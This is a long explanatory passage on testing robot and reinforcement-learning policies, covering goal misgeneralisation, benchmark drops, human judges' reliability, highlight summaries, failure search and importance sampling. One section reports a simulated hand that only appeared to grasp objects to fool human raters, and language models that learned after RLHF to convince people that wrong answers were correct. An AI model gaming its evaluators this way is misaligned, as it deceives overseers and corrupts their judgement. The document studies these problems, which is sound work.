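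*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports a larger drop. π0.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time with one change and 92.5% with another, but only 12.5% with both. The other four policies also fell to between 9.2% and 12.9%. All five rates are close to one in eight, and the benchmark has eight test tasks, so there may have been only one task that any of the policies could complete with both changes.

To measure how much a mid-task change lowers success, a tester has to rule out differences that arose before the change. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with 8,000 pairs of episodes. Both episodes in a pair begin with the same actions, then one continues normally while the other undergoes a change, such as a moved target, a shifted camera or a new obstacle. Across 14 policies, success rates were 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points lower in the changed episodes.

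The best performer, MolmoAct2, solved 80.3% of cases without the mid-task change and 66.9% with it. Its score without the change is well below its usual LIBERO score because the benchmark starts from scenes that other researchers had already made harder. With the change, it failed in 1,336 of the 6,427 cases it had solved without it. SmolVLA had the smallest drop, 11 points, but it had solved just 26.1% of cases without the change and lost more than half of those. Moved targets and camera or sensor problems usually lowered scores the most, while changes in appearance and clutter mostly had a much smaller effect.

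### When two goals coincide in every test

New test scenes can expose memorisation of familiar ones, but they can't reveal a wrong goal that leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal in every scene the test could draw, however many episodes are run. The cup-carrying robot's faulty destination did differ from the right one in 0.2% of the test kitchens, so a long enough random test would probably have revealed the fault.

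An early example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and pits, and earns a reward for collecting a coin, which in the usual version is always at the far right. A computer generates the levels, so testers can easily produce thousands that the agent has never seen, but in all of them reaching the coin also means reaching the end of the level.

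In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on these levels and then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the monsters and jumped the pits, but it often ran past the coin and continued to the end of the level. They called this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that a system stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

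Further agents were then trained with the coin in a random place in a small share of levels. As this share rose, the agents missed the coin less often, and even a few percent made a clear difference. The same variation would help a tester. If the coin were out of its usual place in 2% of test levels, a random sample of 100 levels would include at least one of them about 87% of the time. The tester would still have to look closely at that level, because one failure in a hundred is easy to put down to bad luck.

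A correct reward function does not prevent the problem. CoinRun rewarded agents for getting the coin, as its designers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes further examples with a correct reward. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order and trained alongside an expert that always took the right route. The agent learned to follow its partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong route, the agent followed that partner too, despite losing reward.

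In 2026, Yang and colleagues trained a component to stop their robot when an instruction didn't fit the scene. Their examples of mismatched instructions all came from one group of LIBERO scenes, and their examples of suitable ones all came from other scenes. The component learned to recognise the scenes instead of comparing them with the instruction. When they tested it on tasks the robot could do in the first group of scenes, it blocked all 20 episodes. It would have got an excellent score on a test with the same imbalance as the training data.

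Once they knew which two rules the component had confused, they easily fixed the fault by adding suitable instructions for those same scenes and giving this part of the training less weight. The new version allowed all 20 possible episodes and blocked 166 of 180 impossible ones.

### Telling inability from a wrong goal

A system that scores low in a new environment may be unable to do the task there, or it may be doing a different task well, and the score does not show which. Engineers need to know because a robot that drops things needs better motor control, while one that delivers the wrong object needs training that separates the right object from the wrong one. The second robot may also become more of a problem as its skills improve.

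Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately. Agents that died or got stuck had failed to play the game, while agents that reached the end without the coin had played well but gone to the wrong place. A success rate alone would not have distinguished them.

Emukpere and colleagues do something similar for robots. They trained models to pick up whichever of five objects an instruction named, and recorded three results for each episode: whether the arm held the named object at the end, whether it grasped any object at any point, and whether it finished within 5 cm of the named object. The table shows SmolVLA's results, each from 100 episodes. In the unseen pairings, the object and the place had each appeared in training, but never together.

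| Placement of objects | Grasped the named object (%) | Grasped any object (%) | Finished near the named object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts, as in LIBERO | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Larger shifts | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| Familiar pairings of object and place | 44 | 57 | 100 |
| Unseen pairings | 0 | 31 | 2 |
| Anywhere on the table | 2 | 12 | 4 |

With larger shifts, the arm always finished near the right object but often failed to hold it, which is a problem of ability. With unseen pairings, it still grasped something in 31% of episodes but almost never went near the object it was supposed to pick up. Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the models learn grasping and instruction-following separately.

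The unseen pairings support that conclusion better than the fully random placements do. When objects could be anywhere on the table, SmolVLA rarely grasped anything. Even with a single object, and so no wrong one to choose, it succeeded in only 15% of episodes, so much of the failure there must come from poor reaching and grasping. Measuring how often the arm went to a place where the named object had stood in training would also strengthen the evidence of a wrong target. If it went there most of the time, it would be following a rule about places, but if it went somewhere different each time, it would more likely have no consistent target.

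Game-playing agents can fail in a new environment even when it is easier than the one they trained in. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Are Not Even Close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on simplified versions of the Atari games they had trained on. People did not struggle with the simpler versions, but the agents' scores dropped sharply. In Pong, for example, the opponent's bat normally follows the ball, so an agent can use the bat's position to decide where to move. If the opponent stands still after hitting the ball, the agent loses that cue and starts to miss. The agent may have the right goal, but it depended on a cue that was reliable only in the original game.

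A good score in a new environment can be misleading too. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) made containers in LIBERO heavier by filling them, for example increasing a milk carton from 31.7 g to 308.9 g. The instruction indicated the change ("full carton of milk"), and for open mugs and bowls, the camera images also showed the contents. VLA-JEPA's success rate fell by less than ten percentage points. It may have adjusted its grip and lift, or its usual movement may have been strong enough.

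To find out, Xu compared the ten commands that followed each grasp. Let $\bar d_{OO}$ be the average difference between two episodes with the original object, $\bar d_{XX}$ the average difference between two episodes with the changed object, and $\bar d_{OX}$ the average difference between an original episode and a changed one. The ratio

$$R = \frac{\bar d_{OX}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar d_{OO}+\bar d_{XX}\right)}$$

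is close to 1 if the change alters the robot's commands no more than ordinary variation between runs. For three of the six models it was, so they lifted the heavy object just as they had lifted the light one.

The other three changed their movements, but not in response to weight. SmolVLA lifted more slowly when the instruction mentioned a full carton, but also when it mentioned an empty one. Without the "empty" instruction as a control, the slower lift would have looked like an appropriate response to a heavier carton. VLA-JEPA and another model, π0-FAST, lifted visibly full containers faster, whereas people lift heavier objects more slowly.

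### Does wider randomisation solve the problem?

Developers could address these problems by varying the environments more. They could move the coin, the camera and the objects at random during training, so that the system cannot rely on their positions, and do the same in the test. The CoinRun results show that this can work with only a little variation. The remaining question is how far the benefit extends beyond the variations the developers chose.

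*LIBERO-Pro2.0* gave π0.5 extra training on eight tasks, with ten demonstrations per task and five kinds of change, and then tested it on other tasks with the same kinds of change. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. More than two-thirds of the improvement came from tests with obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With altered cameras, success rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%, even though the extra training had included them. So training with variation can help a great deal, but it doesn't guarantee that the system learns to cope with every kind of change it was trained on.

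More training data may not close the gap. Emukpere and colleagues placed objects anywhere on the table in both training and testing, and increased the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000. SmolVLA's success rate went from 2% to 1%, and π0.5's from 4% to 6%. The random placements made the test more informative because the models could no longer succeed by going to familiar places, but they did not teach the models to find the right object.

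A better test of the reply is to train on one collection of changes and evaluate on another. Two versions of OpenVLA-OFT allow this comparison. One was trained only on the original LIBERO tasks, and the other was also trained on examples from LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of 10,030 altered LIBERO tasks that vary the camera, lighting, background and several other features. On LIBERO-Plus itself, the extra training raised the overall score from 67.9% to 79.6%, and the score for new camera views from 55.6% to 92.8%, according to leaderboard figures that Yang and colleagues reproduce.

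On *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, however, the extra training made almost no difference. With changes made before the episode, the version with extra training scored 59.2% and the version without it scored 59.3%. With changes during the episode, they scored 63.8% and 64.3%. Both versions also scored 0% on one camera change in the LIBERO-Goal tasks, although one of them had done well with the camera views in LIBERO-Plus. The two benchmarks may use camera changes of different sizes, and LIBERO-Goal contributes only two of the eight test tasks. Even so, a developer who had seen the 92.8% would probably have expected the robot to cope with a moved camera.

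Combinations of changes make full coverage even harder. The 42 kinds of change in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* can form 861 pairs and 11,480 groups of three, without counting the different sizes each change could have. Some of these combinations are impossible, and random sampling can cover a useful part of the rest. But LIBERO-CTRL showed that success with individual changes poorly predicts success with combinations, so testers can't safely skip the combinations.

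Random episodes also do not test the effect of anything the developers did not think to vary. LIBERO gives every object the same density, so larger containers are always heavier and a full milk carton weighs the same as an empty one. A tester could run any number of episodes with random colours, positions and camera angles without learning how the robot lifts a carton that weighs as much as a full one should.

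## Can people spot a mismatch by watching, and does choosing what they see help?

A failure counts against a policy only if somebody recognises it. Almost anyone would notice the window robot dropping a cup, but many faults are harder to see, and nobody can watch thousands of episodes with full attention. Researchers have therefore studied how reliably people judge behaviour, and whether showing them the most informative moments helps.

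### How reliable are human judges?

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people can check an autonomous system from a written description of its rules. (STL is signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about timing.) Each of the 62 participants saw 30 starting positions, rather than videos, from a simple grid version of capture the flag. Each position came with rules that restricted where the blue team's robots could be and when. Participants had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win the game for blue, no plan could follow the rules, or some plan could follow the rules and still lose.

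Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would score about 33%, but the rules guaranteed a win in half of the cases, so approving every set of rules without reading it would score about 50%.

Participants tended to err towards approval. Most of their answers were right when the rules guaranteed a win, but most were wrong when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped, without checking whether any plan could lose. Someone who concludes from a few good episodes that a robot has the right goal makes a similar mistake, because that conclusion also covers every situation.

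Participants who knew formal methods scored only somewhat higher. The 13 who knew them best were very confident both when they were right and when they were wrong, so their confidence did not indicate which verdicts were correct. Translating the rules into English did not significantly improve scores, although participants preferred it.

Judging one episode should be easier than judging every possible plan. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people with training in logic decided whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. Those people did better. Their correct answers clearly outnumbered the wrong ones in every case except one, which involved sequences that broke the formula, so they too had more trouble with violations. Neither study gives an error rate for people who watch robots. Siu and colleagues decline to estimate one from their own results because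 real inspectors would have more practice and more to lose from a mistake.

One of their suggestions for countering the bias is to ask people which of several sets of rules is valid, instead of whether a single set is. Robot researchers already use comparisons. In RoboArena, which Wan and colleagues describe, people compare two policies without knowing which is which, and their preferences produce a ranking. Comparing policies removes the temptation to approve everything, but the preferred policy may still be unacceptable.

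Video can also mislead a careful viewer. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. A model learned to predict these choices and then supplied the reward. OpenAI, which took part in the work, reported that one simulated hand learned to move between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with text in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). After training on human feedback, the models were no better at the tasks but were better at convincing people that their answers were correct, so people accepted more wrong answers.

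If training penalises every failure a judge notices, the failures that remain will mostly be ones the judge misses. The people whose approval trained a system may therefore be poorly placed to find what is still wrong with it.

In some recent evaluations, people can also be wrong about the robot even when they judge what they see correctly, because they are watching a generated video. Running a real robot is slow, so researchers use a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what the camera would see next, to generate a video of the episode. Wan and colleagues point out that such a video can show the task succeeding where the real robot would have failed.

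### How missed failures weaken a clean result

If a judge catches only a share $c$ of the bad episodes and never rejects a good one, $n$ episodes without a rejection limit the failure rate to about $3/(nc)$ instead of $3/n$. A judge who catches one bad episode in ten therefore needs 3,000 such episodes to support a limit of 1%, while a perfect judge needs 300.

The same judge's $c$ might be close to 1 for a dropped cup and close to 0 for a hairline crack. A run in which the judge sees no faults can therefore show that the robot rarely drops cups, but not how often it cracks them.

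Testers can estimate $c$ by mixing in episodes they know to be bad. If the judge catches all of ten planted failures, the 95% lower limit on $c$ is $0.05^{1/10}$, or 74%. Fifty clean episodes then limit the failure rate to about 8% instead of 6%. The combined confidence is at least 90%, not 95%, because either limit could be wrong. But testers can plant only failures they have thought of, and the judge may be much worse at catching the others.

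Adding judges helps if they miss different failures. If three people each catch half of the bad episodes and their mistakes are independent, together they will catch 87.5%. But if the robot's hand hides an object, all three will miss the same failure and agree with each other. High agreement, like that found by the Toyota team when a second group rechecked its episodes, is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

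Judges can also reject good episodes. If a judge wrongly rejects a share $f$ of these, the share of all episodes that the judge rejects is $q = pc + (1-p)f$. Solving for the true failure rate gives

$$p = \frac{q-f}{c-f}$$

For example, if a judge catches 80% of bad episodes, wrongly rejects 2% of good ones and rejects 5% overall, the policy's failure rate is probably 3.8%. The correction works only if the testers have good estimates of the catch rate $c$ and the false-alarm rate $f$. When failures are rarer than false alarms, a small error in $f$ can greatly change the estimated failure rate.

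### Showing people critical states

Viewers learn very little from most moments in an episode. On an empty motorway, a self-driving car can speed up or drift slightly without affecting the journey, but when the car in front brakes hard, almost every action except braking is a bad one. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) propose showing people how a policy acts in its *critical states*, where the choice of action strongly affects the outcome.

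Their definition compares the best action with the average one. Let $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the policy's own estimate of the action value of action $a$ in situation $s$, and $|A|$ the number of possible actions. The critical states are

$$C_\pi = \left\{ s \;:\; \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) > t \right\}$$

where $t$ is a threshold that the tester picks. In these situations, choosing at random would turn out much worse than choosing well.

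An alternative definition uses only the policy's action probabilities and counts a situation as critical if a few actions are much more probable than the rest. This makes sense only if the policy gives actions similar probabilities when the choice between them matters little, so Huang and colleagues used a training method that rewards random behaviour where it barely harms performance. They still found the definition based on action values more reliable, because a policy can learn to look random without its behaviour changing much.

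The researchers first tested how people react to faults in a set of critical states from Pong, a game in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. They built the sets by hand, with at most one fault in each, and divided 72 participants into six groups. One group saw only sensible critical states with correct moves. Another saw the policy make a wrong move. A third saw a set with an important situation missing, which suggested that the policy would not recognise certain balls that required a quick move up. Two groups saw harmless situations that the policy treated as critical, and the last learned only that the policy won 95% of its games.

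The wrong move lowered people's trust sharply. Compared with the faultless set, the missing situation did not lower their ratings at all, and the harmless situations did not lower them significantly. People who saw one of these two faults were somewhat more inclined to take over from the policy at critical moments, but the difference may well be due to chance (p = 0.11). Almost half of those who had seen the policy make only correct moves also chose to take over unnecessarily, in a situation like the ones they had watched it handle.

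Huang and colleagues suggest that Pong may be so simple that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt. Noticing a gap is also harder than noticing a mistake, since viewers have to think of the missing situation themselves. This is a serious problem for checking intent. If the cup robot's training never taught it to avoid the cat, its critical states may not include any cats, and the engineers would have to notice that cats are missing from clips of cups and doorways.

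The second study used real trained policies and compared critical states with ordinary viewing. Its 60 participants judged two policies that steered a car along a simulated motorway. The better policy had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once per 700 time steps, while the worse one had trained for 3,000 and crashed once per 640. Some crashes were unavoidable because the policies could steer but not brake. If crashes are independent, a tester would need about 1.3 million time steps per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference in crash rates at the 5% significance level. But the worse policy also failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one handled, and a viewer might spot these failures much sooner.

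To choose the clips, Huang and colleagues ran each policy for 10,000 time steps and kept the most critical tenth of the moments. Many of these looked alike, so the researchers sorted them into ten groups and took the most critical moment from each. One group of participants saw these ten moments for each policy, another saw a one-minute episode, and a third saw how the policies acted in random situations. All participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in several new situations.

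Only people who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy. Those who had seen random situations trusted both policies about equally. Trust ratings showed a similar pattern, but these differences were not statistically significant.

This is the most direct evidence that showing viewers selected situations can work better than showing them ordinary episodes for the same task, although the study compared the critical states with only one minute of ordinary driving. Seeing the critical states also made people less likely to take control from either policy. That is useful if both policies can handle the situations, but dangerous if the selection left out ones they can't.

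Huang and colleagues leave open whether people should trust a policy that performs very well but has strange critical states. They suspect not, because the policy probably has not learned the task properly and will fail somewhere outside its training conditions. If they are right, people can use critical states to spot a wrong goal before it causes a failure. Neither of their studies tested this.

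### Summaries of a policy's behaviour

Showing people critical states is one way to summarise a policy through examples. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists such summaries as one of four ways to explain a policy as a whole. The others are policies simple enough to read, clearer descriptions of the environment, and visual tools for analysis.

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, designed one of the best-known methods, which produces something like a sports highlights reel. Their program runs 50 simulated episodes and scores the importance of every moment as the difference between the best and the worst action value:

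$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The program keeps the five most important moments found so far, replacing the least important when it finds a more important one. Each clip lasts 40 time steps, ten of them after the important moment, so the viewer can see what led up to it and what followed. The program leaves a gap after each chosen moment so that clips don't overlap.

Five clips of nearly the same event would waste the viewer's time. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, therefore compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new moment is more important. Less important moments can then stay in the summary if nothing else in it resembles them.

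Amir and Amir tested both versions with the game Ms. Pac-Man. Participants watched summaries of agents with different levels of skill and chose an agent to play for them. They were significantly more likely to choose the better agent after watching HIGHLIGHTS summaries than after random clips or the first clips from the agent's games. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved their choices further.

The definition of importance affects which moments people see. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) used a later version of HIGHLIGHTS that subtracts the value of the second-best action instead of the worst. The table compares the three definitions for two situations with four possible actions.

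| Situation | Action values | Best minus average | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action is disastrous | 10, 10, 10, 0 | 2.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Only one action works | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 7.5 | 10 | 10 |

A robot walking beside a staircase is in the first situation. The original HIGHLIGHTS formula gives this situation the same importance as the second, while the later formula gives it none. The original is better for an engineer who wants to know whether a robot avoids rare but terrible actions, but it is also more likely to fill a summary with dangers that almost any policy would avoid.

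Amitai and Amir mainly wanted to compare two policies. Two good agents may rate the same moments as important and act identically in them, so separate summaries can look alike even if the agents behave differently elsewhere. Their method, DISAGREEMENTS, runs one agent and checks at every step what the other would have done. When their actions differ, it lets the second agent play for a few steps, records the result and returns it to the point where they differed. The agents later swap roles, because each one reaches different situations in the game.

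Most disagreements are trivial, such as overtaking a car on the left instead of the right. To rank them, the method looks at where each agent ends up after $h$ steps. If $s_h^{L}$ and $s_h^{D}$ are the situations reached by the leading and the disagreeing agent, the importance of the disagreement is

$$\left|V(s_h^{L}) - V(s_h^{D})\right|$$

where $V$ adds together the two agents' own estimates of a situation's value, after putting them on a common scale. A disagreement ranks highly if both agents regard one outcome as good and the other as poor.

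In the first user study, 74 people watched agents play Frogger, in which a frog must cross a road and a river. The best agent scored 110,000 points on average, and the other two scored 55,000 and 50,000. People who watched a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent had trouble picking the better agent. With DISAGREEMENTS, participants did significantly better for all three pairs of agents.

The second study, with 45 people, was closer to the question of intent. The agents drove on a motorway and had been rewarded for different things, such as going fast in the right-hand lane or keeping away from other cars. Participants said which agent showed a given trait more strongly. DISAGREEMENTS helped significantly in one of the two comparisons, but Amitai and Amir attribute most of that advantage to an unlucky set of HIGHLIGHTS clips. They conclude only that DISAGREEMENTS is at least as useful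 as HIGHLIGHTS for this purpose.

Comparing policies in this way can reveal a faulty goal even if nobody has written down the right one. If engineers compare the window robot with a robot that always goes to the sink, the two will behave differently in exactly those kitchens where the sink is not by the window. But if both robots learned to go to the window, they will behave the same everywhere, and the comparison will not reveal the fault. The second policy is therefore useful only if it comes from different training data or a different method.

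### Finding typical examples of a chosen behaviour

All of these methods use the agents' own action values to decide what is important. *RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) lets the tester name a behaviour instead, such as jerky movement or passing close to obstacles. The program then looks for situations that are likely in real use and bring out that behaviour.

They use a self-driving car to explain why both conditions are needed. A search for the worst swerve might find a case where the car is travelling at 60 miles per hour and meets a farm animal on the road. If the car will only drive in New York City, it is more useful to know that it swerves a little whenever a pedestrian steps towards it.

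Suppose that the tester wants examples in which a measured behaviour $b$ is close to a target $b^*$. If $D(s)$ is the probability of situation $s$ in real use, and the same situation always leads to the same episode, RoCUS samples situations in proportion to

$$D(s)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(b(s)-b^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The second factor falls as the behaviour moves away from the target, and $\sigma$ determines how quickly. At a distance of $2\sigma$ it is 0.135, so a situation at that distance will still appear slightly more often than a perfect match if it is ten times as common in real use. Testers can state roughly what share of ordinary situations should count as close enough, and the program works out $\sigma$ from trial runs.

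To draw the sample, RoCUS starts with a random situation, changes it slightly and runs the robot in the new one. It moves to the new situation if that has a higher weight, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the new weight divided by the old one. Over several thousand steps, it visits situations roughly in proportion to their weights.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues first studied a simulated robot that had to cross an area full of obstacles between opposite corners. They sampled episodes in which it stayed close to the straight line between them. A robot controlled by a neural network trained on demonstrations went mostly to the left of that line, although nothing in the task or the network's design favoured a side. They put this down to chance effects in the training data or the training itself. The obstacles in the sampled episodes also lay very close to the robot's path, because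 the network had copied demonstrations that passed tightly around obstacles.

A judge who checked only whether the robot reached the far corner would have missed both findings. Staying close to obstacles may be harmless in a simulator, but a real robot that steers slightly inaccurately could hit them.

In another example, a robot arm had to reach under a table divider, and one of its controllers, which used equations designed by engineers instead of a learned policy, often failed. Zhou, Booth and colleagues sampled its most successful episodes and found that all the targets were on the left. The equations steered the hand around the divider but ignored the rest of the arm, which tended to get stuck when it reached to the right. After the researchers made the hand keep further from the divider, the controller succeeded on both sides.

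They also compared RoCUS with running many episodes and keeping the few most extreme. Running more episodes made these examples more extreme but also more alike, while with fewer episodes they no longer showed the behaviour clearly. RoCUS avoids this trade-off by including milder examples in proportion to how common they are.

The evidence for RoCUS comes from its developers' analysis of controllers they understood well, so it does not show how much other people would learn from the same samples. RoCUS also finds only behaviours that somebody thought to measure. For example, a tester has to realise that cats matter before asking for episodes in which the robot passes close to one.

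### What a selection can hide

Summaries that rely on a policy's own action values may leave out what the policy has failed to learn. Amitai and Amir acknowledge that action values are each agent's own estimates and may be wrong. Suppose the window robot learned to value carrying a cup to the window and carrying it to the sink equally in every kitchen. In the two odd kitchens, the choice is critical under the intended reward, but the robot's estimates are equal, so the formula for critical states gives zero and the robot's worst mistake ranks among its least important moments.

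A better source of action values would solve the problem in this example. Engineers with a good simulator and a reward function they trust can calculate what each action really leads to and use those values to select clips. The two odd kitchens would then rank highest. But the selection would depend on the reward function, which may have no term for the cat either.

Testers could also ask people to list the situations they consider critical, then compare that list with the policy's critical states. Viewers would then not have to notice gaps unaided, which they did badly in the Pong study. In both of their studies, Huang and colleagues asked participants which situations they considered critical before showing them the policy. They also suggest showing people extra situations, critical or not, to correct false impressions of what the policy has learned.

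A summary can show only what happened in the simulated episodes it is drawn from. HIGHLIGHTS ran 50 episodes and DISAGREEMENTS ran ten at a time, and samples that small would probably miss the window robot's fault. In 3,000 simulated kitchens, the fault would almost certainly occur, and the engineers would still watch only five clips. Selection is most valuable when computers can run far more episodes than people can watch, provided that the importance formula gives the right moment a high score.

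Choosing striking clips can also mislead people about how often something happens. If a policy fails in one of 50 episodes and the failure appears in a five-clip summary, a viewer who treats the clips as a fair sample will think it fails 20% of the time instead of 2%. Viewers can also underestimate a common fault, since it may be too mild to ever be chosen.

In the studies by Amitai and Amir, the selected clips sometimes misled viewers. Many people who watched the Frogger summaries thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because one clip showed its frog jumping back and forth between logs. In the driving study, all the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show it in the same lane, so it seemed to prefer that lane. Another misleading clip came from DISAGREEMENTS. The agent was supposed to keep its distance, but the clip showed it driving fast in an empty lane, which made it appear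 less considerate than it was. People's confidence did not differ significantly between the two methods in either study, even though their success rates did.

A more varied summary would reduce this risk. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) created several kinds of summary for a study with 82 people. Some showed situations the agent met often, situations it met rarely, or an equal mixture of the two. Others showed moments when the agent was certain or uncertain about what to do. A mixture gives the viewer some idea of ordinary behaviour, but four or five clips are too few to estimate how often a behaviour occurs.

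It is safer to use random episodes to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, and selected clips to find out what kinds of behaviour exist. In the Frogger study, the average scores would have identified the best agent more reliably than any set of clips. Clips are useful when the score does not capture everything that people want. However, most of these experiments asked people to pick the more skilful policy, and none tested whether people could recognise a policy that scores well while pursuing the wrong goal.

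### Text instead of clips

The newest studies replace the clips with a written description. In *SySLLM* (2025), Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir converted 50 episodes of an agent's behaviour into text and had a language model summarise its habits. The agents had to find a key and unlock a door in a small grid world. One went straight for its target, one could see only the squares around it, and one acted at random.

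Of 192 participants, 75.5% thought that the text summary was better than a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video for understanding the agent. When participants had to recognise the agent by matching a summary to one of three short videos, they did better than guessing with either kind of summary, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two for any of the three agents. However, for the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident in their answers.

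*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to longer episodes and a more complex game inspired by Minecraft. For these, the language model summarises parts of the record separately and then combines the summaries. The paper reports the same preference among 192 participants. A language model can cover far more episodes than a person could watch, so one odd clip should be less likely to shape the whole impression.

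The language model's descriptions were mostly accurate in the 2025 tests. Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning watched two-minute videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. The model's summaries covered about 81% of the students' points, and the students accepted about 82% of the model's points, counting partial matches as half. None of the students who judged it accepted the model's claim that one agent frequently checked for walls.

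Some participants liked the text because it seemed to explain the agent's reasons. One wrote that the agent sometimes turned unexpectedly and that "the summary explains why". But the language model had only a description of the task and a record of what the agent saw, what it did and the rewards it received. It had no access to the network that chose the actions, so any reason it gave for a turn was a guess.

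## Does searching for failures find what random episodes miss?

If a policy fails once in 100,000 episodes, a person watching random episodes will almost certainly never see it fail. Testers can run a *failure search*, in which a program or a person looks for situations where the policy fails, using earlier results to choose what to try next. A good search can find a very rare failure within a few dozen episodes. The raw results don't show how often the policy will fail in real use, but testers can sometimes correct for this.

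### Learning from an agent's earlier mistakes

Rare failures are hard to search for because nearly every trial gives the same result. If 10,000 episodes in a row succeed, the program has no information about where to look next. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, avoided this problem by using weaker versions of the same agent. An agent fails often while it is still learning, and its developers can record those failures without running extra episodes.

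They tested the idea on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove a car around a track, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. In the other, a humanoid robot had to stay standing. The search had five steps:

1. Record every training episode's starting situation, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the training added to the agent's actions, and whether the agent failed. Leave out the earliest episodes, when it failed very frequently.
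2. Train a second neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from a given start.
3. Draw a large batch of new starting situations from the ordinary distribution (1,000 for the car, 10,000 for the humanoid) and let the second network score them, which takes very little computation.
4. Run the finished agent only in the situation with the highest predicted risk.
5. If it succeeds, draw a new batch and repeat.

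The table shows the average number of episodes needed to find one failure. Each entry is the median across five agents, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Task | Random episodes | Failure search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) |

For the humanoid, random testing took an average of 77 hours to find a failure. The search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the second network. Random testing would need over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, which is more than the agent needed for its entire training.

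Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which reran the situations where the agent had failed during training. This usually beat random testing on the humanoid task, taking a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. But one of the five agents had learned to handle all of those situations while still failing in others, so the method missed its remaining failures. A fixed test set made of past failures can go out of date in the same way.

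The search also helped the researchers choose between policies. They compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the results gave no reason to prefer one of the 36 over another. The version picked using the search was over three times as reliable as the one picked using random testing. The researchers could not simply have taken the last version, because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

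The method assumes that weaker versions fail in similar situations to the finished agent. The second network can overestimate the risk everywhere, as long as it ranks the situations correctly. Suppose that half-trained versions of the window robot also carried cups to the window and dropped them in the two odd kitchens, and that the training records listed these as failures. A batch of 1,000 random layouts has an 86% chance of including an odd kitchen, so the search would probably expose the fault in its first episode, while random testing would take 500 episodes on average. If the half-trained robots dropped cups everywhere, the records would be much less useful for finding the odd kitchens.

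### Recovering the failure rate

A search deliberately runs difficult cases too often, so the share of episodes that fail is much higher than it would be in real use. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. Let $D(s)$ be the probability of situation $s$ in real use, as before, and let $q(s)$ be the probability that the test picks it. If $c_i$ is 1 when episode $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

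$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{D(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\,c_i$$

A failure in a situation that the test picks 50 times too often counts for one-fiftieth of a failure. To see why this gives the right answer on average, let $f(s)$ be the probability that the policy fails in situation $s$. The expected contribution of one episode is

$$\sum_s q(s)\,\frac{D(s)}{q(s)}\,f(s) = \sum_s D(s)\,f(s) = p$$

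The $q(s)$ cancels, so testers can choose almost any test distribution, as long as it has some chance of picking every situation in which the policy could fail in real use.

For example, suppose 1% of cups in real kitchens are wet, and a robot drops one wet cup in five but never drops a dry one. Its true failure rate is 0.2%. The engineers make half of their test cups wet.

| | Dry cups | Wet cups |
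|---|---|---|
| Share in real use | 99% | 1% |
| Share in the test | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each failure | 1.98 | 0.02 |

In 1,000 episodes the engineers see about 100 drops, all of wet cups. The raw failure rate is 10%, but each drop has a weight of 0.02, so the estimate is $100 \times 0.02 / 1000$, or 0.2%. A random test of the same length would include about ten wet cups and two drops, but could easily include no drops or five. The engineers would need about 55,000 random episodes to match the precision of their weighted test.

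Now suppose the robot also drops one *dry* cup in 1,000, which raises its true failure rate to 0.3%. The test includes only about 500 dry cups, so no dry cup will fall in 61% of such tests, and the estimate will still be about 0.2%. If one does fall, its large weight raises the estimate by 0.2 percentage points, to about 0.4%. The estimates are right on average, but most individual tests underestimate the failure rate.

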